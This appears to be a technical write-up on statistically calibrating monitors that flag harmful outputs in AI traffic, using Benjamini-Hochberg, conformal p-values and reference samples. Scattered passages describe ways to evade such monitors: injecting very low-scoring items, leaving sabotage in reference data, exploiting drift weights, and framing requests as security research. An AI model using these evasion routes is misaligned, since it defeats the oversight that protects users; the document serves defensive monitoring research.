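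The same region can be used to test whether any bell curve fits. Roquain and Verzelen found that this test rejected the textbook curve for many classic genetics data sets, but never rejected the whole family of bell curves. With 10 million items, the test can detect fairly subtle departures. For example, Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom has only slightly heavier tails than a bell curve, but they would make about 60% of plug-in BH's flags false in the running example. The test would detect this distribution because its cumulative counts differ from those of any bell curve by about 20,000 items at some scores.

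The check would not catch the slower decline above 3.5. At 90% confidence, it allows for random variation of about 3,900 items in the cumulative count, and the slower decline shifts that count by fewer than 600. The expected number of false alarms at the BH threshold is 84, so benign tails could produce several times as many without failing the check. Collecting more traffic would help slowly, because the allowance for random variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of items. Even then, the check would accept up to πₘₐₓ × m surplus high scores as possible harm.

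In this model, flagging any item whose score does not follow the common bell curve also counts as a correct discovery. Suppose 1,000 harmless questions about cybersecurity score around 5, just like the 1,000 harmful items. All 2,000 are real effects by the theorem's definition, so plug-in BH can meet its 10% target while more than half of the items that reviewers receive are harmless. Plug-in BH finds items with unusual scores for the traffic, and how often those items are harmful depends on the monitor.

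### Learning from the low-score side

A monitor flags only high scores, and harmful items should rarely have very low ones, so the low end of the distribution may be almost purely benign. *Estimating minimum effect with outlier selection* (Carpentier, Delattre and colleagues, 2018) studies this one-sided case. Its example is a network of pollution sensors, where local sources can raise a reading above the city's background level but cannot lower it. Formally, the paper assumes that a contaminated score is at least as likely as an uncontaminated one to exceed any given threshold.

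They still assume a bell curve for the uncontaminated scores, but estimate it from two scores in the low tail, those ranked m^(1/4) and m^(3/4) from the bottom. With m = 10 million items, these are the 56th and 177,827th lowest scores, at about −4.39 and −2.10 in the running example. The distance between them gives the standard deviation, and the higher score then gives the mean.

Carpentier and colleagues prove that BH with these estimates keeps the false discovery rate close to the target even when up to 90% of the items are contaminated. Under slightly stronger conditions, its recall also matches that of BH with the true values. This result is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the two matching situations in that theorem's proof require some harmful items with very low scores.

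The guarantee is weak for any realistic amount of traffic. The false discovery rate can exceed its target by up to a constant times log m / m^(1/16), where m is the number of items. At 10 million items this expression is about 5.9, almost exactly its maximum over all m. Since a false discovery rate cannot exceed 1, the bound is uninformative unless the constant is small.

The estimates are also fairly noisy. The 56th lowest score varies by about 0.03 from one batch to another, and extrapolating from the low tail to the high tail magnifies this into a threshold error of about 0.08. With a 10% target, the false share would typically be between 7% and 14%. The median estimators are far more precise when harm is rare, so the one-sided method is mainly useful when harm may be common.

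The procedure by Barber and Candès replaces the bell curve with the assumption that benign scores are symmetric around zero. As Arias-Castro and Chen describe it, the method estimates the false share at a threshold t as

(1 + number of scores at or below −t) / (number of scores at or above t),

and chooses the smallest t at which this is no more than α. In the running example, about 84 items score −4.30 or less and 841 score 4.30 or more, which gives an estimate of 10.1%. The low count varies by about nine from batch to batch, so the resulting false share stays within a percentage point or so of the target most of the time. The method counts real items as far out as the threshold itself, so it does not have to extrapolate from the middle.

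A monitor's benign scores probably lack this symmetry. Harmless questions about cybersecurity or self-harm can resemble harmful ones and score high, and there is no reason to expect as many items to look exceptionally harmless by the same margin. Many scores also cannot go below zero. A developer could transform the scores to make the benign ones symmetric, but only by knowing the benign distribution. In the example where only the high tail thins out slowly, the low tail would still look like a bell curve, so the Barber-Candès procedure would make about the same error as plug-in BH, and about 42% of the outputs it flagged would be benign.

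The assumption that harmful items do not score unusually low is more plausible, since a monitor that violated it would be a poor one. But attackers could deliberately break it. If someone sent 50 items that scored below −5, the 56th lowest score would move from −4.39 to about −4.86. This would raise the estimate from Carpentier and colleagues' method to 1.2 standard deviations and reduce recall in the running example from 76% to about 15%. A hundred items below −8 would stop the Barber-Candès procedure from flagging anything. The attacker would need to know how to produce such scores, and a monitor with a minimum score might make them impossible. Neither attack would noticeably affect the median estimators.

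Tian and colleagues do not need to assume that scores are symmetric across cases. Their method takes several measurements of each case, splits them at random into two halves, and averages each half. The sum of the two averages is the test score, and their difference is a comparison score. A real effect adds to the sum but cancels out in the difference. Without an effect, and if the measurement errors are symmetric, the two scores are interchangeable, so the comparison scores show how often large values arise by chance. The method therefore controls the false discovery rate exactly for any number of cases, without assuming a normal distribution.

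A developer could obtain repeated measurements by running a language-model judge several times on each item. But the method treats an item as null only if its average measurement is zero or some other known baseline. Repeated runs measure how much the judge's scores vary on a single item, but not how much benign items differ from one another. A harmless cybersecurity question that the judge rates as suspicious every time would still count as a discovery.

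## Calibrating on a reference sample of benign interactions

Every method that learns the benign score distribution from the traffic must assume something about its shape, such as that it is a bell curve or symmetric. A developer who also has a separate sample of harmless interactions doesn't need such an assumption. The monitor scores this reference sample exactly as it scores the traffic, and the developer counts how many reference items score at least as high as each new item.

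### Conformal p-values

With n reference items, a new item's conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

Suppose nine reference items score 0.02, 0.05, 0.07, 0.11, 0.13, 0.18, 0.24, 0.31 and 0.46. A new item that scores 0.29 has two reference scores above it, so its p-value is (1 + 2)/10 = 0.3. Scores of 0.95 and 0.9999 both exceed all nine reference scores, and both give a p-value of 0.1 because the p-value depends only on the new item's rank.

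These p-values are valid if a benign new item is exchangeable with the reference items, meaning that reordering the n + 1 scores would not change their joint distribution. Without ties, the new item is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the highest score) to n + 1. Its p-value is its rank divided by n + 1, so the values 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), ..., 1 are all equally likely. In the example, a benign item has exactly a 30% chance of getting a p-value of 0.3 or less. In general, the chance of a p-value of t or less is t(n + 1), rounded down, divided by n + 1, which is never more than t. Ties can only make the p-values larger. None of this depends on the shape of the benign distribution, so the p-values are valid for heavy-tailed scores and ratings from 1 to 10 as well as for bell curves.

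The 1 in the numerator counts the new item itself. Mary and Roquain (2022) point out in *Semi-supervised multiple testing* that without it, an item that outscores the whole reference sample gets a p-value of zero, and the p-values are no longer valid. With 132,100 reference items, about 76 benign items in every 10 million would outscore the whole sample, and without the 1, BH would flag all of them at any target level.

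Conformal p-values handle both examples where plug-in BH failed. If the benign scores thin out slowly above 3.5, so do the reference scores, and the count includes them. If 1,000 harmless questions about cybersecurity score as high as the 1,000 harmful items, a large reference sample from the same kind of traffic contains such questions in the same proportion. BH with a 10% target then flags almost nothing, which is disappointing but correct, because at least half of the flags would be false at any threshold.

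### Why one sample can serve every item

All the p-values come from the same reference sample, so they share its errors. If the sample happens to contain unusually few high scores, all the p-values are too small. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, calculate that any two benign p-values have a correlation of 1/(n + 2), where n is the size of the reference sample. This correlation is tiny, but its effect adds up over millions of items. Fisher's combination test, for example, merges all the p-values into a single test of whether any outliers are present. When new items outnumber reference items three to one and both samples are large, its false-alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the intended 5%.

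BH does not have this problem. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values are positively dependent, which roughly means that if one benign p-value is larger, the others are more likely to be large too. Benjamini and Yekutieli had shown in 2001 that BH controls the false discovery rate under this kind of dependence. Intuitively, a benign item is most likely to get a tiny p-value when the reference sample has too few high scores. The other p-values are then small as well, so the list is long and the false alarm makes up a smaller share of it.

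Mary and Roquain prove the same result by counting, and they need only exchangeability. For a given threshold, let A be the number of reference items at or above it, B the number of benign traffic items and R the number of all traffic items. BH with conformal p-values picks the lowest threshold at which the estimated false share,

m/(n + 1) × (1 + A)/R,

is at most α. The true false share is B/R, which equals B/(1 + A) times (1 + A)/R. At the chosen threshold it is therefore at most

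B/(1 + A) × α(n + 1)/m.

Now start with a threshold below every score and raise it past one benign or reference item at a time. If A reference items and B benign traffic items are still above the threshold, each of them is equally likely to be the next to drop out. The average value of B/(1 + A) after that step is

A/(A + B) × B/A + B/(A + B) × (B − 1)/(1 + A) = B/(1 + A),

so on average the ratio does not change. (Once A is zero, it can only fall.) BH decides where to stop using only the scores it has already passed and the number of items left, and such a rule cannot raise the average. The ratio starts at m₀/(n + 1), where m₀ is the number of benign items in the traffic. Multiplying by α(n + 1)/m gives

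FDR ≤ α × m₀/m,

the same limit as for BH with a known benign distribution.

This limit holds for every n. Mary and Roquain credit an earlier proof to Weinstein and colleagues, who were working on a different problem, and add a lower bound. The FDR is at least m₀/(n + 1) times the whole-number part of α(n + 1)/m, so it equals α × m₀/m when α(n + 1)/m is a whole number. A more cautious developer could use a version of BH that allows for any dependence, but for 10 million items it would divide the target level by about 17 without any benefit here.

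Exchangeability is still a demanding condition. It fails if the reference sample contains harmful items, or if it comes from older or different traffic.

### How many reference items BH needs

Suppose five new items score 0.95, 0.88, 0.52, 0.29 and 0.09. The nine reference scores above give them p-values of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. At a 20% target, the BH limits are 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.16 and 0.20, so BH flags the first three items. If the third item had scored 0.29 instead, BH would have flagged nothing, even though two items outscored the whole reference sample. With nine reference scores, no p-value can be below 0.1, which exceeds the first two limits, so BH flags either at least three of the five items or none.

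In general, no conformal p-value can be below 1/(n + 1), and BH flags k items only if the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m. Flagging k items therefore requires

n + 1 ≥ m/(αk).

Mary and Roquain recommend this as a rule of thumb, with k as the number of real effects that BH would find if the benign distribution were known. In the running example with μ = 5 and a 10% target, BH finds 757 harmful items, so the developer needs about 132,000 reference items. If only one harmful item were detectable, the developer would need 100 million reference items, which is ten times the traffic.

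The next table shows BH's results in the running example for reference samples of different sizes. The last column gives the range covering the middle 80% of runs with at least one flag.

| Reference items | Runs with any flags | Harmful items flagged, on average over all runs | False share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132,100 | 55% | 425 | 7% to 21% |
| 1 million | nearly all | 750 | 6% to 14% |
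| 10 million | all | 755 | 8% to 12% |
| Known distribution | all | 757 | 9% to 11% |

With 132,100 reference items, the result depends on the highest reference score. If that score is below about 4.44, BH flags every item that scores above it, including around 770 harmful ones. If it is higher, BH flags nothing. The rule of thumb therefore gives a sample size closer to the bare minimum than to a comfortable one. A million reference items give nearly full recall, and a sample as large as the traffic also makes the share of false flags fairly stable.

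Mary and Roquain's simulations show a similar transition. With 1,000 items and a 20% target, they varied the reference sample from one item to 50,000. In one setting, half of the items were real effects and about 250 were detectable, so the rule gives 20 reference items. In another, only ten were real effects and about eight were detectable, so the rule gives 625. In both settings, recall approached that of BH with a known distribution when the reference sample was around the predicted size. When real effects are common, five or ten reference items can be enough, however many items are tested. Monitoring for rare harm requires a much larger reference sample because few of the items are real effects.

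They also prove that if n is much smaller than m, no procedure using the same scores can both keep the FDR close to its target and match the recall of BH with a known distribution in every case. The proof constructs two situations that are nearly impossible to tell apart. Roughly, in both situations a few items score far above the whole reference sample. These items are harmful in one situation, while in the other they are benign items with scores too rare to appear in a small sample but common enough to appear among millions of items.

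The theorems leave a wide range of reference sample sizes unresolved. For 10 million items and a 10% target, the impossibility proof applies only to reference samples below about 17,000. The positive result requires about 59 billion reference items to give the procedure a 75% chance of finding at least as large a share of the real effects as BH would find with a known distribution and a 9% target. Mary and Roquain call the constant behind the 59 billion figure an artefact of the proof, and the simulations are a better guide.

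Their real application is close in size to the running example. Astronomers searching for faint galaxies had 3.3 million candidate bright spots in telescope data. As a reference sample they used 2.3 million dark spots with the sign reversed, assuming that noise produces bright and dark spots equally. BH with a 20% target flagged 105 candidates. If at least 50 galaxies were detectable, as Mary and Roquain suppose, the rule requires 330,000 reference items, and the sample was seven times that size.

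The astronomers got their reference sample with almost no extra work, but a developer has to find harmless interactions. Having people check 132,100 items at five minutes each would take about 11,000 hours. Using unchecked traffic would avoid that work, but a sample of that size would contain about 13 harmful items.

### A guarantee for the sample actually drawn

The FDR guarantee averages over both the traffic and the choice of reference sample. A developer usually draws one sample and uses it for months, so an unlucky sample produces the same error every day. With a million reference items in the running example, about one sample in ten would lead to a false share of 14% or more, averaged across batches.

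Bates and colleagues show that, for a fixed p-value cutoff t, the true false-positive rate varies across reference samples, following a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is t(n + 1) rounded down. Its mean is at most t, and its relative spread is about 1/√(nt). With 1,600 reference items and a cutoff of 0.01, the spread is about 25%, so the true rate could still exceed 1.5%. At the BH threshold in the running example, the spread is about 35% with a million reference items and 11% with 10 million.

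They also show how to get a guarantee for the particular reference sample drawn. The developer first chooses δ, the acceptable chance of drawing a sample for which the guarantee fails. The true probability that a benign item outscores the j-th highest reference item varies between samples like the j-th smallest of n numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The developer can therefore calculate upper limits b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ ... ≤ bₙ that hold for all n of these probabilities at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. An item with the conformal p-value j/(n + 1) is then given the larger p-value bⱼ.

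If the limits hold, the new p-values are valid for this reference sample. If the items are also independent, the p-values are independent once the sample is fixed, so the original BH proof applies and the FDR for this sample is at most α.

There are many possible sets of limits, and the choice matters a great deal in the tail. A standard confidence band for a distribution adds the same amount to every p-value. With 10 million reference items and δ = 0.1, it adds about 0.0004, or 46 times the p-value at the BH threshold. Bates and colleagues instead use a generalised Simes inequality, which keeps small p-values small. For δ = 0.1 and small j, their recommended version gives approximately

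bⱼ = (4.6 + 1.4 × (j − 1))/n.

The smallest possible p-value is now 4.6/n instead of 1/(n + 1), so the minimum reference sample is 4.6 times as large, or about 610,000 items in the running example. With 10 million reference items, BH flags about 724 harmful items and 53 benign ones, compared with 757 and 84 when the benign distribution is known. Losing 33 correct flags seems reasonable in exchange for a guarantee that holds for nine out of ten reference samples, but the loss is this small only when the reference sample is very large.

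For large samples, Bates and colleagues also offer an approximate correction that shrinks as j grows. It becomes negligible when BH flags many outputs, whereas the Simes correction never becomes negligible. A third version, which they calibrate by simulation, combines the advantages of both.

Even with a valid guarantee for the sample, the FDR is still an average over batches of traffic. Gazin (2024), in *Asymptotics for conformal inference*, works out how much the false discovery proportion itself varies when both samples are large. If nearly all items are benign, its standard deviation is about

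α × √((1/m + 1/n)/T),

where T is the p-value at the BH threshold. In the running example this is 1.5 percentage points with 10 million reference items and 3.6 with a million. The proportion would then stay below about 12.5% and 16%, respectively, 95% of the time. Gazin's proof assumes that the share of harmful items does not shrink as the number of items grows, so it does not strictly cover very rare harm, but the figures agree well with the table above. The formula also shows why collecting far more reference items than traffic brings little benefit: the 1/m term remains.

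### Letting the monitor learn from the traffic

So far the monitor's scores have been fixed in advance. The traffic contains unlabelled examples of the harms the developer wants to find, and a monitor trained on them could better separate harmful outputs from benign ones. However, training a classifier to tell the reference sample from the traffic and using its output as the score could make the p-values far too small. The classifier could memorise the reference items and then rate benign traffic as suspicious just because it was not in the reference sample.

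Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022) solve this in *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee*. Their method, AdaDetect, has four steps.

1. Split the reference sample into a training part and a calibration part.
2. Mix the calibration part with the traffic, and train a classifier to tell the training part from the mixture.
3. Score each item in the mixture by how strongly the classifier assigns it to the mixture.
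4. Calculate conformal p-values for the traffic from the calibration scores, and run BH.

The classifier is trained without information about which items in the mixture come from the calibration part. Any memorising therefore affects calibration items and benign traffic equally, so their scores remain exchangeable and the FDR guarantee holds even if the classifier is useless. Harmful items occur only in the mixture, so a good classifier gives them higher scores. Marandon and colleagues show that the ideal classifier ranks items in the best possible order, even though most of the mixture is benign.

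They tested AdaDetect on public data sets with 5,000 reference items and 1,000 items to classify, 100 of which were novelties (the items to find). The table compares its recall with that of a detector trained only on benign examples, at a target false discovery rate of 10%.

| Data set | Isolation forest, benign examples only | AdaDetect with a random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 45% | 99% |
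| Credit card | 39% | 85% |
| KDDCup99 | 56% | 99% |
| Mammography | 5% | 48% |
| Musk | 0% | 4% |

On average, at most 10% of the items each method flagged were false discoveries. The choice of classifier affected how many novelties were found, and a support vector machine found 40% of them in the Musk data. On images of handwritten digits, AdaDetect with a convolutional network found 93% of the novelties, while the same kind of network trained only on benign examples found 3%.

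Novelties made up a tenth of the items in these tests, and there is good reason to doubt that the gains carry over to rare harm. Marandon and colleagues' theorem on recall requires the harmful share to be much larger than √(V/m), where V measures the complexity of the classifier (its VC dimension) and is at least 1 for any useful classifier. Even with V = 1 and m = 10 million items, √(V/m) is about 0.0003, three times the harmful share in the running example. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a gain here, though one is still possible.

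A developer could make the problem easier by discarding every item that scores below a cutoff chosen in advance, in both the reference sample and the traffic. In the running example with μ = 5, a cutoff of 3 leaves about 13,500 benign items and 977 harmful ones, so the harmful share rises to nearly 7%. The remaining benign and reference items are still exchangeable. AdaDetect could then learn from their other features, such as their text. The developer would still need to collect as many reference items as before, because only about one in 740 would pass the cutoff.

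*Full conformal novelty detection* (Lee, Popov and Ren, 2026) describes two drawbacks of AdaDetect's random split. It leaves fewer reference items for training and for calibration, and different splits can lead to different flags, so someone could keep trying splits until they liked the result. The paper's method uses the whole reference sample for both training and calibration. It replaces p-values with e-values, which are non-negative measures of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the item is benign. Unlike with p-values, a larger e-value means the item is more suspicious.

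In the simplest version, the developer trains one scoring model on the reference sample and the traffic together, with no labels separating the two. The developer then finds the lowest threshold at which the estimated share of false flags is within the target. Each traffic item that scores at or above the threshold gets the e-value (n + 1)/(1 + A), where A is again the number of reference items that do so, and every other traffic item gets zero. The e-value form of BH then finds the largest k for which the k-th largest e-value is at least m/(αk), and flags the items with the k largest e-values.

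This procedure controls the FDR under any dependence between the e-values, so Lee and colleagues can train a separate model for each item and even choose the type of model item by item. Doing this with ordinary conformal p-values can break the guarantee. They report higher recall than earlier methods in simulations and on a set of ordinary and malicious prompts, especially when reference items are scarce. Training a separate model for each of 10 million items would be impractical, so a large monitor would have to use each model for many items.

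The basic method still needs a large reference sample. The largest possible e-value is n + 1, and flagging k items requires each to have an e-value of at least m/(αk), so the minimum sample size is the same as for BH with conformal p-values.

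## Contaminated, outdated or mixed reference data

Unchecked past traffic is the easiest reference sample for a developer to get, and it comes from the right users and products. But a sample of the minimum size, 132,100, contains about 13 harmful items, which are enough to stop BH from flagging anything. A single harmful item with μ = 5 has a 71% chance of scoring above 4.44, and BH flags nothing if any reference item scores above that.

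### How clean the reference sample must be

Collecting more of the same traffic doesn't solve the problem. Write e for the share of reference items that are harmful, and suppose their scores have the same distribution as those of the harmful items in the traffic. In a large reference sample, the conformal p-value of an item with score s is close to the share of reference items that score s or more:

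(1 − e) P₀(s) + e P₁(s).

BH can put its threshold at s only if this is at most α times the share of the traffic that scores s or more, which is (1 − π) P₀(s) + π P₁(s). Rearranging gives

[1 − e − α(1 − π)] × P₀(s) ≤ (απ − e) × P₁(s).

The left side is positive for any realistic e, so the right side must be positive too. BH can therefore flag harmful items only if

e < α × π.

In the running example, this limit is 0.1 × 0.0001, or one in 100,000. The share of harmful items in the reference sample must be at most a tenth of the share in the traffic for a 10% target, and at most a hundredth for a 1% target. A better monitor does not raise the limit, because it also gives high scores to the harmful items in the reference sample.

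The next table shows BH's results in the running example with a very large reference sample, μ = 5 and a 10% target.

| Harmful share of the reference sample | Harmful items flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 757 | 84 |
| 1 in 1 million | 749 | 75 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 702 | 39 |
| 1 in 110,000 | 552 | 6 |
| 1 in 100,000 or more | practically none | practically none |

Unlabelled past traffic contains the same proportion of harmful items as new traffic (e = π), so BH estimates that about 100% of the flags would be false at any threshold. With 10 million past items as the reference, BH flags anything in only about one run in 1,000, when the ten highest scores across both samples all happen to come from the new traffic. Fitting a bell curve to the traffic avoids this problem because so few harmful items hardly affect the fit.

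### Lost recall is more likely than extra false alarms

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, work out what contamination does to the false-positive rate. Suppose the reference sample has n₀ benign items and n₁ harmful ones, and the monitor flags any item with a p-value of t or less. They prove that a benign item's chance of a flag is at most

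t − n₁/(n₀ + 1) × (r − t),

where r is the expected share of the harmful reference items that score above the corresponding threshold. If r is greater than t, the false-positive rate is below t and the monitor loses recall. This is the usual case, since a monitor that is any good gives harmful items high scores more often than benign ones. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) applies the same reasoning to particle physics, where traces of a new particle can leak into the background sample. The leak makes the particle harder to find but does not produce false discoveries.

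The bound exceeds t if the harmful reference items score unusually low, for example because they come from attackers who know how to fool the monitor. Even if r is zero, the bound is only t × (n₀ + n₁ + 1)/(n₀ + 1), so a reference sample with 1% low-scoring harmful items raises the false-positive rate by at most about 1% of its value. The counting proof for BH gives the same factor for the false discovery rate, because adding items to the reference sample never reduces the number of reference scores above a threshold.

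Small errors in every reference item can do more damage than a few harmful items. *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses* (2026) simulated a related problem, selecting cases with high values when the reference values contain measurement errors. The procedure either lost much of its recall or went well over its FDR target, depending on the direction of the average error. Errors that averaged zero still reduced recall by more than 20%.

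### Cleaning the sample

Deleting the highest scores to remove harmful items from the reference sample also removes some benign items, which makes the benign tail look thinner than it is. Suppose a developer uses 10 million past items as the reference sample and correctly estimates that 1,000 are harmful. About 189 of the 1,000 highest scores still belong to benign items. If the developer deletes all 1,000, BH with a 10% target flags about 834 harmful items and 278 benign ones, so 25% of the flags are false. If the developer instead estimates that 2,000 are harmful and deletes that many, 59% of the flags are false.

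Bashari and colleagues propose Label-Trim, in which people check only the highest-scoring reference items and remove those they confirm to be harmful, so every benign item stays in the sample. They tested it on three tabular and six image data sets. The next table gives averages over the image data sets for a target false-positive rate of 1% and a budget of 50 labels. The last two columns compare recall with that obtained using the untreated sample.

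| Harmful share of the reference sample | False-positive rate, untreated | False-positive rate, top scores deleted | False-positive rate, Label-Trim | Recall gain, Label-Trim | Recall gain, perfectly clean sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 17% | 17% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 52% | 55% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 79% | 96% |

They also tried using the 50 labels on randomly chosen items and keeping only the benign ones as the reference sample. This found nothing at the 1% target, because a reference sample of at most 50 items cannot give a p-value below 1/51.

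The Label-Trim theorem covers a single test with a fixed p-value cutoff t and requires at most t(n + 1) labels, where n is the size of the reference sample. At the BH threshold in the running example, with 10 million reference items, that allows only 84 labels. In one experiment, the method still kept to its target when the number of labels exceeded the limit. A developer can also avoid the limit by fixing a score cutoff in advance and checking every reference item above it. The counting proof then applies again, and the FDR can exceed its target only by a negligible amount.

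With a cutoff of 4.2, people would check about 921 of the 10 million reference items, which would take 77 hours at five minutes each. BH would then do practically as well as with a clean sample of 10 million. Checking a random sample of the minimum size would take more than 100 times as long and give much worse results.

But the reviewers have to be accurate. If they miss a tenth or more of the harmful items above the cutoff, the remaining contamination exceeds the limit of α × π and BH flags almost nothing. If they wrongly discard half of the benign items they check, about 20% of BH's flags are false. Subtle sabotage that reviewers miss stays in the reference data, which makes later sabotage of the same kind harder to flag.

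Another option is to filter the reference sample by something other than the monitor's score, such as account age. *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (Wang, 2026) analyses such filters for prediction intervals, and part of its argument applies here. If harm is rare and the filter keeps a share c of the benign items and a share d of the harmful ones, the harmful share of the sample changes from e to about e × d/c. Reducing that share from one in 10,000 to below one in 100,000 requires a filter that keeps harmful items less than a tenth as often as benign ones.

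The filter must also keep high-scoring benign items as often as low-scoring ones. Leaving out accounts that do security research would break this condition and again make the benign tail look too thin. The paper's guarantees also depend on an independent audit. By the rule of three, the audit would need about 300,000 random checks, none of which find harm, to show that fewer than one in 100,000 of the remaining items are harmful.

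### When benign traffic changes

A clean reference sample goes out of date as the developer releases new models and products and attracts new users. Suppose 1% of benign items are security questions, with scores centred on 2 instead of 0. With an accurate reference sample and a 10% target, BH finds about 360 of the 1,000 harmful items and raises 40 false alarms, nearly all of them security questions. Then a new coding product doubles the share of security questions to 2%. If the developer keeps the old reference sample, BH raises about 94 false alarms, and 20% of its flags are false.

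The developer can correct for this by giving each reference item a weight. The weight w is the likelihood ratio, which says how much more common items with the same features have become among benign traffic. Here security questions get a weight of 2 and everything else gets about 0.99. The weighted conformal p-value of a new item is

p = (w of the new item + total w of reference items scoring at least as high) / (w of the new item + total w of all reference items).

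In the example, weighting brings the false share back to 10%, with about 268 harmful items and 30 false alarms. The method assumes covariate shift, where the mix of features changes but items with the same features keep the same score distribution. If a new model writes longer replies and the monitor scores long replies higher, weighting by topic will not help.

### BH with weighted p-values

*Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2023) proves that each weighted p-value is valid on its own, but that the p-values can lose the positive dependence BH relies on. The paper proposes weighted conformalized selection, which controls the FDR exactly if the weights are right. For each item, the procedure recalculates the p-values of all the other items as if that item belonged to the reference sample. It then runs BH on those p-values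 to set the item's cutoff, and a final step removes some of the selected items. Doing this directly for 10 million items would require computing 100 trillion p-values.

*Almost Controlled* (Lim, 2026) proves that BH does not always control the FDR, settling a question that had been open for three years. BH had controlled it in all of Jin and Candès's experiments. One counterexample, with 80 reference items, eight new items and a 10% target, has an FDR of 11.4%. The excess comes from a few reference items with very large weights. If the sample contains fewer of them than expected, benign p-values fall. In the counterexample, this shortage also causes a block of other items to be flagged, which raises BH's p-value cutoff when benign items are most likely to fall below it.

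The counterexample is extreme, since its largest weight is 137 times the smallest. Lim also searched by computer for the worst cases and never found an FDR above 1.52 times the target, though the searches covered at most 1,024 new items. The proved bound is much looser. It limits the relative excess over the target to at most order √(Bm/(nα)), where B is the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, m is the number of new items and n is the number of reference items. With 10 million new items and B = 2, the developer would need nearly 8 billion reference items to guarantee an FDR below 13% when running BH at 10%. In practice, errors in the weights are probably a bigger concern.

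Weighting also makes the reference sample effectively smaller. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) points out that a new item's p-value cannot be lower than the item's share of the total weight. If the weights average 1, an item with a weight of 100 needs a reference sample 100 times as large as an item with a weight of 1 does, to reach the same minimum p-value. Multiplying the item's own weight by a random number between 0 and 1 removes this minimum, but an obviously harmful item can then go unflagged if the random number is large.

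Hennhöfer and Preisach fit a smooth curve to the weighted reference scores, which detected anomalies in cases where the standard method found nothing. Their p-values are valid only in the limit of a large reference sample. Beyond the highest reference score, the p-values also depend on the assumed shape of the curve, so the method requires an assumption about the tail, which conformal p-values were supposed to avoid.

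### When the weights are estimates

The developer rarely knows the weights. A common way to estimate them is to train a classifier to tell reference items from current traffic and convert its probabilities into likelihood ratios. In a simulation with a 10% target, *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) compared unweighted p-values with versions that used estimated and true weights, and found that weighting restored FDR control. However, the exact guarantee no longer holds when the weights are estimated.

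An example from Gazin shows that a small error in the weights matters more in the tail. Reference scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and new scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/3, so the correct weight for a score x is proportional to exp(−2x). If the developer uses exp(−2.133x) instead, an intended false-positive rate of 20% becomes 21.4%. At a p-value of 0.0000084, the BH threshold in the running example, the same error raises the number of false alarms by 64%.

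A classifier trained on current traffic can also mistake new kinds of harm for drift. Suppose a new attack uses a format that is 1,000 times rarer in the reference sample than in current traffic. The classifier may give these items a weight of 1,000, and with a million reference items their p-values cannot be below about 0.001. BH would then miss the attack however high its scores were. To avoid this, a developer could restrict the weights to broad features such as language, product and topic, but this would miss some real drift.

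Collecting a new reference sample is often simpler. Recent traffic is up to date and needs no weights, and it is nearly clean once people have checked the highest-scoring outputs. Reviews of recent flags already supply many of the labels. The developer can use the sample until the traffic changes noticeably.

### A valid overall rate can hide an unfair one

Even a perfect reference sample can give poor results for some kinds of traffic. In the earlier example, 1% of benign items are security questions. Here we also assume that half of the 1,000 harmful items are about security. The next table compares a single BH run on all the traffic with separate runs for security and non-security traffic, each with its own reference sample and a 10% target.

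| Group | One run: harmful found | One run: false alarms | Separate runs: harmful found | Separate runs: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 181 | 40 | 134 | 15 |
| Everything else | 181 | fewer than 1 | 351 | 39 |

The single run meets its 10% target overall, but 18% of the security flags are false, compared with 0.2% of the others. People who ask harmless security questions get 99% of the false alarms. The benign security scores also raise the common threshold to 5.36, which is needlessly strict for everything else. Separate runs use thresholds of 5.62 for security and 4.47 for the rest, and find about a third more harm in total. Fiction and medical conversations could cause the same problem if their benign scores are higher than those of small talk.

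Efron (2008), in *Simultaneous inference*, found the same pattern in brain scans of six dyslexic children and six others. When he analyzed all 15,443 locations together at a 10% false discovery rate target, he found 198 significant differences, nine of them in the back half of the brain. When he analyzed the halves separately, he found 281 in the front and none in the back.

Efron gives a formula that links the two approaches. For a group A and a given score threshold,

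false share in A = overall false share × (A's share of benign items above the threshold) / (A's share of all items above the threshold).

In the example, security accounts for 99% of the benign items above the threshold and about 55% of all items above it. The ratio of these shares is 1.8, so an overall false discovery rate of 10% becomes 18% for security. A developer who reviews flags from all groups in one list can use this formula to check whether some groups need their own threshold.

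Splitting the tests into groups and applying Bonferroni to each one weakens error control, since two groups that each have a 5% chance of any false alarm have nearly a 10% chance between them. Efron argues that splitting doesn't weaken control of the false discovery rate, because if 10% of the flags in every group are false, so are 10% of all flags. The argument holds only if each group has a reasonable number of flags. If all the traffic is harmless and the developer runs BH at the 10% level separately on 20 independent groups, the chance of at least one false alarm, and therefore the FDR across all groups, is 88%.

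Splitting also requires more reference items. Suppose we split the original running example into 20 equal groups with the same base rate and score distributions. By the usual rule of thumb, each group needs the same 132,000 reference items as the whole, because it has a twentieth of the items but also a twentieth of the detectable harm. The total rises to about 2.6 million. A small group with a high base rate needs far fewer, such as about 7,500 for the security group in the table.

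For small groups, Efron suggests estimating the overall false share from all the data and using the group's own data only to estimate the ratio in the formula. In a simulation where the group made up 1% of 5,000 cases, the standard deviation of the log estimate was 1.6 times that of the overall estimate, compared with about ten times if only the group's data had been used. But the method assumes that benign scores have the same distribution in every group, which is not true of the security questions.

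Separate thresholds also give attackers a reason to disguise harmful requests. A harmful item with μ = 5 has a 70% chance of detection among ordinary traffic but only 27% among security questions, where the threshold is higher. Presenting a request as security research therefore helps an attacker even if the wording does not lower the score. Groups based on product or account type are harder to manipulate than groups based on what the user writes.

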